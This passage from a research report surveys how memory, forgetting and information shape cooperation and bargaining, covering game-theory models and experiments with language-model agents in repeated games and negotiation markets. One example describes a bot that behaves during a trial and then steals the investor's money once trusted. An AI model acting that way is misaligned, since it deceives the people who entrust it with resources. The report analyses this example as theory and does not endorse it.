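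The benefit for trust also depends on seeing the supplier's actual move. In 2025, Kovařík, Nathaniel Sauerberg, Lewis Hammond and Conitzer found that simulation may fail to help in trust games if it reveals only the probabilities with which the other player will choose its moves. In the example, the supplier could toss a coin to decide whether to deliver. Paying would then earn the buyer 0 on average, the same as walking away, so the buyer would gain nothing from simulating the supplier. Without the threat of simulation, the supplier would have no reason to deliver.

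### Forgetting as commitment

A predictor can be worse off because of what it knows, so an agent may gain by discarding information. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) explores this with a hypothetical pill that erases chosen memories. Other players can see who takes it.

In one example, a bazaar vendor asks $10,000 for a rug. The buyer offers $4,000 but would pay up to $12,000, and the vendor values the rug at $2,000. Each side thinks there is a small probability that the other will never give in. Neither changes its offer, so they wait until one accepts the other's price. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul developed this model of bargaining in 2000.

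If the buyer gives in at once, the buyer gains $2,000. If the vendor gives in, the buyer gains $8,000. The vendor faces the same choice, gaining $2,000 by selling for $4,000 or $8,000 by selling for $10,000. In equilibrium, both pretend to be stubborn and give in at a random moment. Suppose each minute of waiting reduces the value of a deal by a fraction β, so that a minute's delay costs the buyer $2,000β. For the buyer to be just willing to wait, the vendor must give in with probability β/3 per minute, because the chance of gaining an extra $6,000 is then worth $6,000 × β/3 = $2,000β.

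Each side can therefore expect to gain no more by waiting than the $2,000 it would get by giving in at the start. Together they can expect at most $4,000 from a sale worth $10,000 to them, so the haggling destroys more than half the value. With β = 0.1 and π = 5%, the haggling can last up to 90 minutes.

Now suppose the buyer takes the pill in front of the vendor, and from then on keeps forgetting how long they have been haggling. The vendor's refusals used to work because the longer the vendor held out, the surer the buyer became that the vendor was stubborn. A buyer who can't tell the first minute from the fiftieth will never reach that conclusion. The vendor sees this and accepts $4,000, which gives the buyer a gain of $8,000.

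Schlegel and Sun construct this equilibrium but don't show that it is the only one. They also give the pill only to the buyer. If the vendor could take one too, each might try to be the first to forget, just as players in the game of chicken race to commit first.

Forgetting can also help a seller, as in an example that Schlegel and Sun take from Wei Dai. The same customer visits a shop on two days and may buy one item each day. The item is worth the same to the customer on both days, and the seller thinks that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A seller who remembers the first visit charges 0.3 on the first day. On the second day, the price is 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. A customer who foresees this will sometimes hold back to get the lower price:

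| Item's value to the customer | Share of customers | What happens | Seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | 40% | Buys at 0.3, then at 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 30% | Waits, then buys at 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Below 0.3 | 30% | Never buys | 0 |

The seller averages 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45. A seller known to forget the first visit would charge 0.5 on both days. Half of all customers would buy twice, so the seller would average 0.5. Remembering gives the seller more information about the customer, but the customer changes behaviour to hide it. A seller who kept the record but could promise not to use it would also average 0.5.

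In another example, forgetting protects an established company against a rival's signal. A rival that pays to enter a market shows that it expects to win the profitable part, since entering would otherwise not be worth the cost. If the company draws this conclusion, it will retreat to a niche. But if it can't remember whether the rival has just entered or has always been there, it can't draw that conclusion. If the rival is likely enough to have been there all along, there is then an equilibrium in which the company keeps the profitable part and a rival that would have to pay to enter stays out.

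Visible forgetting can benefit both sides too. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers of information want to inspect it before paying, but once they have seen it they no longer need to buy it. An agent that could inspect the information and then provably forget it if no deal followed would solve this problem.

People can't forget on demand or prove that they have forgotten. An AI agent can delete data, but its owner might have kept a hidden copy, and a seller who suspected this would treat the agent as if it remembered. Schlegel and Sun suggest using trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program they are running. These are vulnerable to some attacks, such as inferring secrets from how long a computation takes.

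### The value of recall

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure what a better memory is worth. A player has perfect recall if it never forgets what it once knew or did. The value of recall is the following ratio, with both payoffs calculated under the same definition of equilibrium:

value of recall = player's payoff with perfect recall / player's payoff without it

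Perfect recall restores only information the player once had. In one of their examples, a player averages 2/3 without recall and 3/2 with it, so the value of recall, which is the ratio of the two, is 9/4. The player could earn 2 if it also learned the result of a chance event it had never observed. The researchers exclude that gain because it comes from new information rather than memory, and this report would call it a gain from context.

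When there is no opponent, perfect recall can't hurt a player who plays optimally, since the player can ignore whatever it remembers, and it can help a great deal. Suppose a player earns 1 only by choosing left twice and then right twice, but forgets after each choice that it has already chosen. Its best strategy is to toss a coin every time, which succeeds once in 16 tries on average. With perfect recall it always succeeds, so recall multiplies its expected earnings by 16.

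With an opponent, the value can fall below 1. Berker and colleagues describe an investor, Alice, who can let a bot manage a small sum of money after a free trial. If the bot misbehaves during the trial, Alice stops and receives some compensation. If it behaves during the trial, it gets the money and can then invest it honestly or steal it. With Alice's savings set at 0.1, the payoffs are:

| What happens | Bot gets | Alice gets |
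|---|---|---|
| Alice walks away | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bot misbehaves in the trial | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bot behaves in the trial, then steals | 3 | 0 |
| Bot behaves both times | 2 | 1 |

A bot with perfect recall would behave during the trial and then steal. Alice expects this and walks away, so the bot gets 0.

If the bot can't remember whether the trial is over, it has to behave with the same probability p on both occasions. If Alice trusts it, it earns 2p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − p² on average, which is highest when p = 1. The bot always behaves because trying to steal is too likely to end the game during the trial. Alice can therefore trust it, and the bot gets 2 while she gets 1. The value of recall for the bot is 0/2 = 0, and giving the bot perfect recall also cuts Alice's payoff from 1 to 0.1.

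The bot benefits from forgetting only if Alice knows that it forgets. If she believed it had perfect recall, she would walk away. Berker and colleagues compare this result with the work on simulation, where a player can also benefit from giving others a reason to trust it.

### Reputation and the target's memory

In the rug example, the vendor's power depends on the buyer's memory. Anyone who makes threats to build a reputation likewise depends on other people's memory. Carrying out a threat usually hurts the person who made it, and is worthwhile only if it persuades others to give in later.

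In 1989, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine studied the value of such a reputation in a game where a patient player meets a long series of opponents, each of whom plays once and knows what happened before. They showed that if the opponents think there is even a small chance that the patient player is the kind that always takes a certain action, the patient player can earn almost as much as if it could commit to that action.

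Suppose each target starts with a 1% belief that the threatener always punishes refusal, and gives in if punishment seems more than 50% likely. A target who refuses must therefore think punishment is at most 50% likely. If the threatener then punishes, Bayes' rule at least doubles the belief that it always punishes, from 1% to at least 2%, then 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%. After at most six punishments, everyone gives in, even if the threatener is an ordinary player that would prefer not to punish anyone. In a long enough game, the threatener loses a negligible share of its total payoff by punishing six times.

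The threatener's leverage here comes mostly from the targets' memories. If each target knew nothing about earlier rounds, the belief would stay at 1%, and the threatener would gain nothing by punishing anyone.

Schlegel and Sun illustrate their point that "reputation doesn't work on the forgetful" with a mafia that extorts a different business every day. Each owner offers a high or a low payment, and the mafia either accepts it or kills the owner. The owners fear that the mafia might be reckless and kill everyone who offers too little. A mafia that only wants money therefore has a reason to act recklessly, so that later owners hear about it. In equilibrium, all the owners pay the high amount.

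An owner who took the pill alone would gain nothing, because the mafia would still kill anyone who made a low offer, to impress the others. But if all the owners took the pill together while the mafia watched, killing would no longer impress anyone, so the mafia would accept low payments from then on. This presumably works only if the owners think the mafia is unlikely to be truly reckless, since forgetting doesn't protect them from a killer who isn't trying to build a reputation.

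Reputations can form even when records are short, though how much memory they need depends on the game. In 2014, Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz studied customers who see only a seller's most recent actions. An opportunistic seller behaves well until its visible record is clean, cheats, and then starts rebuilding its record. Harry Pei later found that in some games a patient seller can secure almost the full benefit of commitment even if each customer sees only the seller's latest action.

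Erasing the whole record is rarely a good defence, because the memory that makes an agent vulnerable to threats also lets it respond to good treatment. The buyer in the bazaar avoids this problem by forgetting only how long the haggling has lasted, while remembering the rules, the prices and what the rug is worth.

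## Experiments with language-model agents that remember different amounts

In the models discussed so far, the researchers chose each player's strategy or method of learning. They don't specify either for a language model, so they need experiments to find out how it uses a longer record. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues first tested agents that all saw the same number of past rounds, then paired agents that saw two rounds against agents that saw 80.

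### Cooperation at different history lengths

The experiment used seven models that anyone can download, ranging in size from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B. All the players in a game were copies of the same model. Liu and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own total payoff in the long run, and said that there was a 99% chance of another round with the same opponents. Games lasted up to 500 rounds, with three runs for each setting. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the agents played three other games:

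- In the trust game, two players get 10 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. Defecting against a cooperator pays 20.
- In the public goods game, three players can each keep 1 point or contribute it. Contributions grow by half and all three players share the total equally, so contributing costs a player half a point and gives each of the others half a point.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims differ, both receive the lower one, but the lower claimant also gets a bonus of 2 and the higher claimant pays a penalty of 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.

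The table gives cooperation rates (in per cent) for five of the 28 combinations of model and game:

| Past rounds shown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, public goods | 3.8 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 64.5 | 45.8 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 34.8 |
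| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

One or two rounds of history usually raised cooperation sharply, as the theory of reciprocity would predict. Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations as "memory cursed". In all 18, agents cooperated less with 80 rounds of history than with two, by between 3 and 85 percentage points. In the other ten, cooperation stayed above 90% with two or more rounds of history.

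Cooperation depended on the game as well as the model. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma at every history length from one to 80, but it hardly cooperated in the trust game when it saw 80 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 84.9% of the time when it saw three rounds of history, but less than half as often when it saw five.

Lower cooperation sometimes greatly reduced the agents' payoffs. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B averaged 8.59 points a round with two rounds of history and 5.19 with 80. But in the traveler's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate fell from 88.9% to 8.0% while its payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97, apparently because the agents mostly claimed 4 instead of 5.

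### Why a longer record can reduce cooperation

Liu and colleagues think a defection in a long record keeps provoking new defections. Suppose two agents have been defecting for a long time and both happen to cooperate twice in a row. If they see only the last two rounds, they now see only cooperation, but if they see the last 80, they still see 78 rounds of defection.

They tested this in the trust game by replacing the older part of an 80-round history with invented rounds of mutual cooperation:

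| Cooperation rate | Two real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds, then two real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45.0% | 2.2% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 84.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 36.3% |

The prompt was as long as before, so its length cannot explain the collapse. All five models cooperated more with a long, friendly record than with a two-round one. But when 40 of the 80 rounds were real, cooperation fell back to 11% for Gemma-3-12B and 12% for Llama-4-Scout.

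In a second test, the agents gave only their moves, without written reasoning. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the trust game, compared with 6.9% of rounds when it reasoned first. For each model, Liu and colleagues highlight the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation the most, which exaggerates the typical effect. Across all 28 combinations of model and game at this history length, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, lower in four and the same in seven. The decline in cooperation can also happen without written reasoning, as when GPT-OSS-120B's rate fell from 90.6% to 1.6% in the trust game.

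Liu and colleagues also counted words in the agents' reasoning. With longer histories, cooperative words became rarer (57% rarer for GPT-OSS-20B), while defensive words such as "risk" and "betray" stayed about as frequent. To test whether the style of reasoning affects behaviour, they trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game and from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, which was not part of the training.

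This result is weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems, because the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Liu and colleagues did not select the examples by their final move, but 98% of the forward-looking examples they collected ended in cooperation. A comparison with a model trained on equally cooperative examples that reason in another way would help separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the cooperation. An agent that always cooperates would also be easy to exploit.

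### Similar results with people

Liu and colleagues compare their models to the participants in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Ma and colleagues controlled memory by hiding who was playing whom. In groups of eight, 368 students played 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a randomly chosen, anonymous member of their group. Before each choice, they saw their last zero to four rounds with that person. Everyone in a session saw the same number of rounds.

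Students who saw two past rounds cooperated most in the second half of the game, about 60% of the time, which was significantly more than those who saw none or four. Most students were more likely to cooperate the more often their partner had cooperated. When students saw a longer record, pairs that were already cooperating were less likely to stop, but students were slower to try cooperating again after a run of mutual defection. Ma and colleagues also found that past defections influenced the students more than past cooperation did.

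Cooperation declined much less among the students than in some language models. It eventually rose above 50% in every session in which students saw any history, while GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell to 36% with five rounds of history. Four rounds may be too few to show what people would do with 80, but the model Ma and colleagues fitted to their data predicts a further decline.

In short games too, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* that models could cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but often became unforgiving after a defection. Longer memory tended to increase cooperation in the simulated populations described earlier, where unsuccessful strategies died out. The models that Liu and colleagues tested kept the same weights throughout, so an unforgiving strategy could persist even if it earned little.

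### Two rounds against eighty

The results so far concern agents with equal histories. To test unequal histories, Liu and colleagues paired an agent that saw two rounds with a copy of the same model that saw 80. They report how often each agent cooperated but not what it earned, so readers have to work out the payoffs from the rules.

For the trust game, this requires an assumption. Liu and colleagues based their games on those in Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, where the two players of the trust game have different payoffs, and their own description of the rules is ambiguous. The average payoffs they report fit a version that is the same for both players, in which a lone defector gets 20 and a lone cooperator gets 2. In that version, an agent's average payoff is

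4 − 2 × own cooperation rate + 16 × partner's cooperation rate − 8 × share of rounds in which both cooperate.

Liu and colleagues do not report the last of these quantities, so each payoff in the unequal pairs is a range:

| | Short-memory agent cooperates | Long-memory agent cooperates | Short-memory agent earns | Long-memory agent earns | Each earns if both see 2 rounds | Each earns if both see 80 |
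|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 38.0% | 17.7% | 4.7–6.1 | 8.3–9.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.3% | 5.3% | 4.0–4.4 | 7.0–7.5 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 32.3% | 4.2% | 3.7–4.0 | 8.7–9.1 | 8.4 | 4.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.7% | 30.5% | 5.6–8.1 | 7.5–9.9 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.2% | 12.9% | 4.4–5.4 | 7.9–8.9 | 8.2 | 4.7 |

The long-memory agent earned more than its partner with every model. Its lead is exactly 18 times the difference between the two agents' cooperation rates, because the unknown quantity affects both agents equally. The lead ranges from 1.8 points a round for Mistral-7B to 5.1 for Llama-4-Scout.

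With every model except perhaps Mistral-7B, the agent with the longer memory earned more than it would have if its partner had also seen 80 rounds. It is less clear whether it earned more than it would have if both agents had seen only two rounds. Llama-4-Scout's long-memory agent certainly did. The other four models' agents also did if the two agents cooperated in the same rounds no more often than chance would predict, but agents that respond to each other may well do so more often.

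Llama-4-Scout's payoffs create a memory dilemma like the one Schmid and colleagues found, except that here the longer memory is the tempting choice. An agent would earn more by seeing 80 rounds, whatever its partner saw. It would earn at least 8.7 instead of 8.4 against a partner with a short record, and 4.3 instead of at most 4.0 against a partner with a long one. But if both agents chose the long record, each would earn about half as much as if both had chosen the short one.

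The long-memory agents also influenced their partners, but mostly to their own disadvantage, because most short-memory agents cooperated less with them. Llama-4-Scout's short-memory agent cooperated in 32% of rounds against a long-memory partner and 45% against another short-memory agent. Gemma-3-12B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.3-70B showed the same pattern, while Mistral-7B's short-memory agent cooperated slightly more with a long-memory partner.

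The long-memory agents probably did not use their records to predict or manage their partners. The long-memory Llama-4-Scout agent defected in about 96% of rounds, and always defecting requires no memory. If its partner had kept cooperating in 32% of rounds regardless, an agent that always defected would have earned about 9.2, slightly more than the long-memory agent did. The longer record may have only made the agent less cooperative, which happened to earn it more against a partner that kept trying to cooperate. Pairing the short-memory agent with a program that always defects would show how much of the gain requires memory.

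### Groups of three

In the public goods game, cooperation rates are enough to calculate exact payoffs, because each contribution has the same effect whatever the others do. These are the average payoffs when one agent saw two rounds and the other two agents saw 80:

| | Short-memory agent earns | Each long-memory agent earns | Each earns if all see 2 rounds | Each earns if all see 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
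| Gemma-3-12B | 1.27 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.25 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.86 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1.44 | 1.45 | 1.41 | 1.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

GPT-OSS-20B's short-memory agent contributed in 38% of rounds, while the two long-memory agents contributed in 5%. The short-memory agent earned less than the 1 point a round it could have secured by never contributing. But the long-memory agents also earned less than they would have in a group where everyone had a short memory. The same is true of Mistral-7B. Llama-4-Scout's long-memory agents did slightly better than in such a group, but their lead over the short-memory agent was only 0.01 and their cooperation rates varied widely between runs.

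An agent with a longer memory than both of its partners has a better chance of gaining. Liu and colleagues tested such groups too, but report only the whole group's average cooperation rate, which was 28.2% with GPT-OSS-20B. At that rate, the long-memory agent would have earned more than 1.24, the average in an all-short-memory group, if it contributed in fewer than about 19% of rounds. This is plausible because the model's long-memory agents contributed in only 5% of rounds in the other mixed groups.

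Liu and colleagues describe the long-memory agents' distrust as contagious. Results for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B fit this description, since their groups contributed less when one or two members had long memories. But Llama-4-Scout's groups contributed more, with rates of 82.6% with no long-memory agents, 88.7% with one and 90.1% with two. The rate fell only when all three agents had long memories, to 45.8%, and that figure varied by 24 points between runs.

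### The same record in different models

Because both sides used the same model, the agents differed only in how much they saw, but the experiment can't show what happens when a model that is good at exploiting others gets the longer record. Liu and colleagues also never told an agent to exploit its partner. They didn't tell either agent how much the other could see, so forgetting couldn't work as a visible commitment the way it did for the buyer in the rug example.

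Models differ greatly in how they treat an opponent they could exploit. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments alongside ten classic strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim. The language models got identical prompts that showed up to 20 past moves of the current match. Even in the longest format, only about one match in eight would go beyond 20 rounds, so the agents usually saw the match's full history.

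Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in tournaments full of defectors, which badly hurt their results. Anthropic's Claude was the most forgiving, but still did better than OpenAI's model when the two played each other. The models, especially Gemini, often used the record of past play to guess their opponent's strategy. They played very differently despite having equal access to that record, and a longer one might be more useful to a model like Gemini than to one that would keep cooperating regardless.

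These models (gemini-2.5-flash, gpt-4o-mini and claude-3-haiku) were small even by the standards of 2025, and those that Liu and colleagues used are also well behind the leading models of late 2026. *CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues, tested six newer models, including some from the Gemini 3 family, on the same four games. All six defected when they played a game only once. Repeating the game encouraged cooperation, but far less when their partners varied. Binding contracts and neutral mediators produced more cooperation than repetition did. All players in the repeated games could see the past rounds, so the results don't show whether a newer model would benefit from seeing more than its opponent.

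In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) shortened some agents' record of the game partway through. Four models, including a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, each played 20 rounds against a program that always defected. From round 14, some agents saw only the last three rounds and others only the last seven. Compared with earlier rounds, cooperation fell by 4.4 points among agents that saw three rounds, 7.0 among those that saw seven, and 5.4 among those that kept their full record.

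Monoli and colleagues interpret this as a settled pattern of retaliation that continued after the evidence for it was gone. The result for the shortened records has a simpler explanation. The opponent defected in every round, so the last three rounds gave an agent as much reason to defect as the full history did. A shorter record can help two agents stop retaliating only if the opponent is willing to cooperate.

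### Lessons stored from past games

Agents can also use lessons from games against other opponents. In *MEMO* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model plays 2,000 games against versions of itself, reviews some of them and writes down lessons. It merges new lessons with similar old ones and deletes any two that contradict each other. Selected lessons then go into its prompt, along with instructions that did well in the practice games. The model's weights do not change.

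Xie and colleagues tested this on five two-player games, including two negotiation games and a simple form of poker, against three other models that had no stored lessons. GPT-4o-mini's average win rate rose from 25.1% to 49.5%, and a small Qwen model's rose from 20.9% to 44.3%. The games are zero-sum, so the extra wins came at the opponents' expense.

Not all of the improvement came from memory. Xie and colleagues switched the parts of the method on and off in three of the games, with these results for GPT-4o-mini:

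| Method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| No practice | 23.8% |
| Choosing the best instructions by tournament | 27.1% |
| Stored lessons only | 34.2% |
| Tournament, with some games restarted from rare positions | 41.6% |
| Tournament and stored lessons | 48.1% |
| All three | 50.2% |

Stored lessons added 21 points when the model otherwise used only the tournament, but only about 9 when it also practised from rare positions. Some of the gain came from correcting very poor play. In the card game Briscola, GPT-4o-mini won 0.3% of its games with the standard prompt and 42.7% with the full method, but asking it to reason step by step was enough to raise its win rate to 30.4%.

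The lessons were about how to play a game rather than about a particular opponent. In one negotiation game, the rules did not mention that the two players valued the goods differently. The model discovered this and learned to find out its opponent's preferences before making an offer. In this report's terms, such a lesson is context when the model faces its next opponent, because it comes from games that the opponent never played. The theorem about fixed short-memory opponents does not rule out a gain from such lessons, since it assumes that the player already knows how the opponent behaves.

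GPT-4o-mini's lessons also helped some other models. In a negotiation game called Two Dollar, they raised the win rate of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite by 35 percentage points and that of the stronger Grok-4-Fast by 23. But they lowered Grok-4-Fast's win rate by 8 points at Briscola and 6 at poker, two games it already played well. Xie and colleagues suggest that the borrowed lessons interfered with Grok-4-Fast's own better strategies.

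## Bargaining between AI agents: what better models and more information bought

Most of the agents in the last section only chose whether to cooperate. Agents that trade on someone's behalf also have to agree on terms, and each side usually has information the other would like, such as the lowest price it would accept. An agent may get better terms because it runs on a more capable model, has more information about the other side, or remembers earlier dealings with it.

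### What decides a price

Suppose a supplier can make a part for $60 and a buyer would pay up to $100 for it. These are their reserve prices. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal and determines how they split the $40 gain.

The price depends partly on outside options. In 1950, John Nash proposed that two bargainers should split equally whatever they gain over having no deal, which here means a price of $80. If the buyer could get the same part elsewhere for $80, they would have only $20 to split, and the price would be $70.

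Patience matters too. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein analysed bargainers who take turns making offers while the value of a deal shrinks with every round of delay. If δ₁ is the fraction of value that the first proposer keeps after a round's delay, and δ₂ is the same for the other side, the first proposer gets this share of the total gain:

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If each side loses 10% of the deal's value with each round of delay, the first proposer gets 53%. If the proposer loses only 5%, its share rises to 69%. When there is time for only one offer, the proposer can ask for almost everything, because the other side's only alternative is no deal. An agent can also do better if it can credibly hold out, as the forgetful rug buyer could.

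Two bargainers who each know only their own reserve price may miss deals that would benefit both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under broad conditions, no voluntary way of bargaining can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites this theorem as context for its finding that even the strongest agents missed some of the possible gains from trade.

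Each side gains by exaggerating, which makes a deal harder to reach. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a buyer and a seller who each name a price at the same time, and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Suppose each reserve price is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. In one equilibrium, the buyer names two-thirds of its reserve price plus $8.33, and the seller names two-thirds of its own plus $25. With reserve prices of $100 and $60, they name $75 and $65 and trade at $70. If the buyer's reserve price is $80 instead, it names $61.67, below the seller's $65, so they don't trade, although both would gain from a deal at $70.

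### What a record of earlier deals can change

The most direct use of memory in bargaining is to reveal the other side's reserve price. Memory may also help an agent recall that another supplier exists or that the other side tends to settle just before a deadline, but it can't make the agent more patient or create another supplier.

Suppose a buyer who would pay up to $100 can make only one offer, and thinks the supplier's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $20 to $100. Its best offer is $60. The supplier accepts half the time, so the buyer gains $20 on average. If the buyer knew the cost, it could offer just above it and gain $40 on average.

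The buyer can get part of that knowledge from last month's price. If the supplier accepted $50 then and its cost hasn't changed, the buyer can offer $50 again and be sure of a deal. A buyer without a record of that price would have offered $60, so the record saves the buyer $10 at the supplier's expense.

However, a supplier that expects this may refuse $50 the first time, even if its cost is only $30. The customers in an earlier example similarly held back from a shop that remembered them.

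Telling an agent the other side's reserve price gives it as much information about that price as any record of past interactions could. Experiments on disclosure therefore also indicate how much memory could help an agent, even if the agents in them have never interacted before.

### Opus against Haiku

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used trades of real goods to test the effect of a better model. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each had $100 to spend. The agents then traded on Slack without consulting anyone. In the run that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

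Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The same people brought the same goods and instructions to every run, so a difference in results should come from the model. These are Anthropic's estimates of the effect of having Opus instead of Haiku, with the probability of a difference at least that large if the model made none:

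| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.1% |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 5.7% |
| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 3.0% |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 1.5% |
| Satisfaction with each deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 37.8% |

The average price was about $20, so the better model was worth 12% or 13% of the price to a buyer or a seller. A broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Some of the advantage seems to have come from opening prices. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35.

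The price estimates cover only completed deals. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, they overstate how much better it was at haggling.

### Whether people noticed

The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from all four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run.

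That difference could easily be due to chance. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for it to be statistically significant, so the survey could have missed a modest preference. Participants also ranked whole bundles of purchases and sales, in which a few dollars on one item may matter less than getting the right item.

### Models and instructions

Some participants asked for tough negotiating and others for friendliness, but the choice made little difference. Sellers who wanted an aggressive agent got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Buyers who wanted one did not pay less.

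Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled follow-up. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Anthropic then reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

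Participants had also ranked ten books themselves. When comparing two of these books, the agent agreed with its owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. Missing context about an agent's own side can therefore limit a deal as much as missing context about the other side.

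Instructions may matter more when people put more work into them. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which entrants designed and refined prompts for negotiating agents. The agents then played more than 180,000 negotiations, and the researchers were surprised to find that warmth mattered. The two results are compatible, since a line about being tough in a ten-minute interview is a much smaller change than a prompt written to win a tournament.

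### What a stronger model does better

Stronger models also had an advantage in other experiments, although its size varied. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes retail negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2% more than when both sides' agents were equally capable. Some agents also failed to stay within the buyer's budget. One buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, and the agent agreed to pay $900.

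Capability can also increase the total gain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) used fixed prompts to test models on supply-chain contracts and found that capability determined both how much of the available gain the agents realised and how reliably they avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

A weak model may lose partly by revealing information. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), agents and people bargained over a sale in which any price from $225,000 to $235,000 was acceptable to both sides. People usually settled near $230,000. Two small models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, revealed their reserve prices early and consistently closed at $225,000. If a stronger opponent benefits from such a disclosure, both capability and information explain its better deal. Experiments that only swap models, such as Project Deal, cannot separate the two.

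Two larger studies compare models. *PieArena* (2026) uses business-school cases in more than 25,000 negotiations between agents and 167 sessions between people, and reports that leading agents negotiate as well as MBA students. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) covers a Yale study of which of five leading models does best, and why. Yale's announcement of December 2026 does not name the models or the winner.

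### When both sides know everything

To isolate the effect of information, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had copies of the same model trade with each other and changed only what they knew. They tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in three settings:

- In multi-resource trade, two agents swap goods that they value differently, exchanging up to eight messages.
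- In single-good bargaining, a buyer and a seller negotiate one price.
- In the double auction, three buyers and three sellers each name one price at the same time. The highest bid meets the lowest ask, the second-highest bid meets the second-lowest ask, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

The agents always knew their own values or costs. In trade and the auction, "coarse" information added a ranking, such as which good the other side preferred or which buyer valued the item most. "Full" information added everyone's exact values and costs. The instructions told every agent to maximise its own gain. The table shows how much of the greatest possible total gain some of the models achieved:

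| Setting | Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
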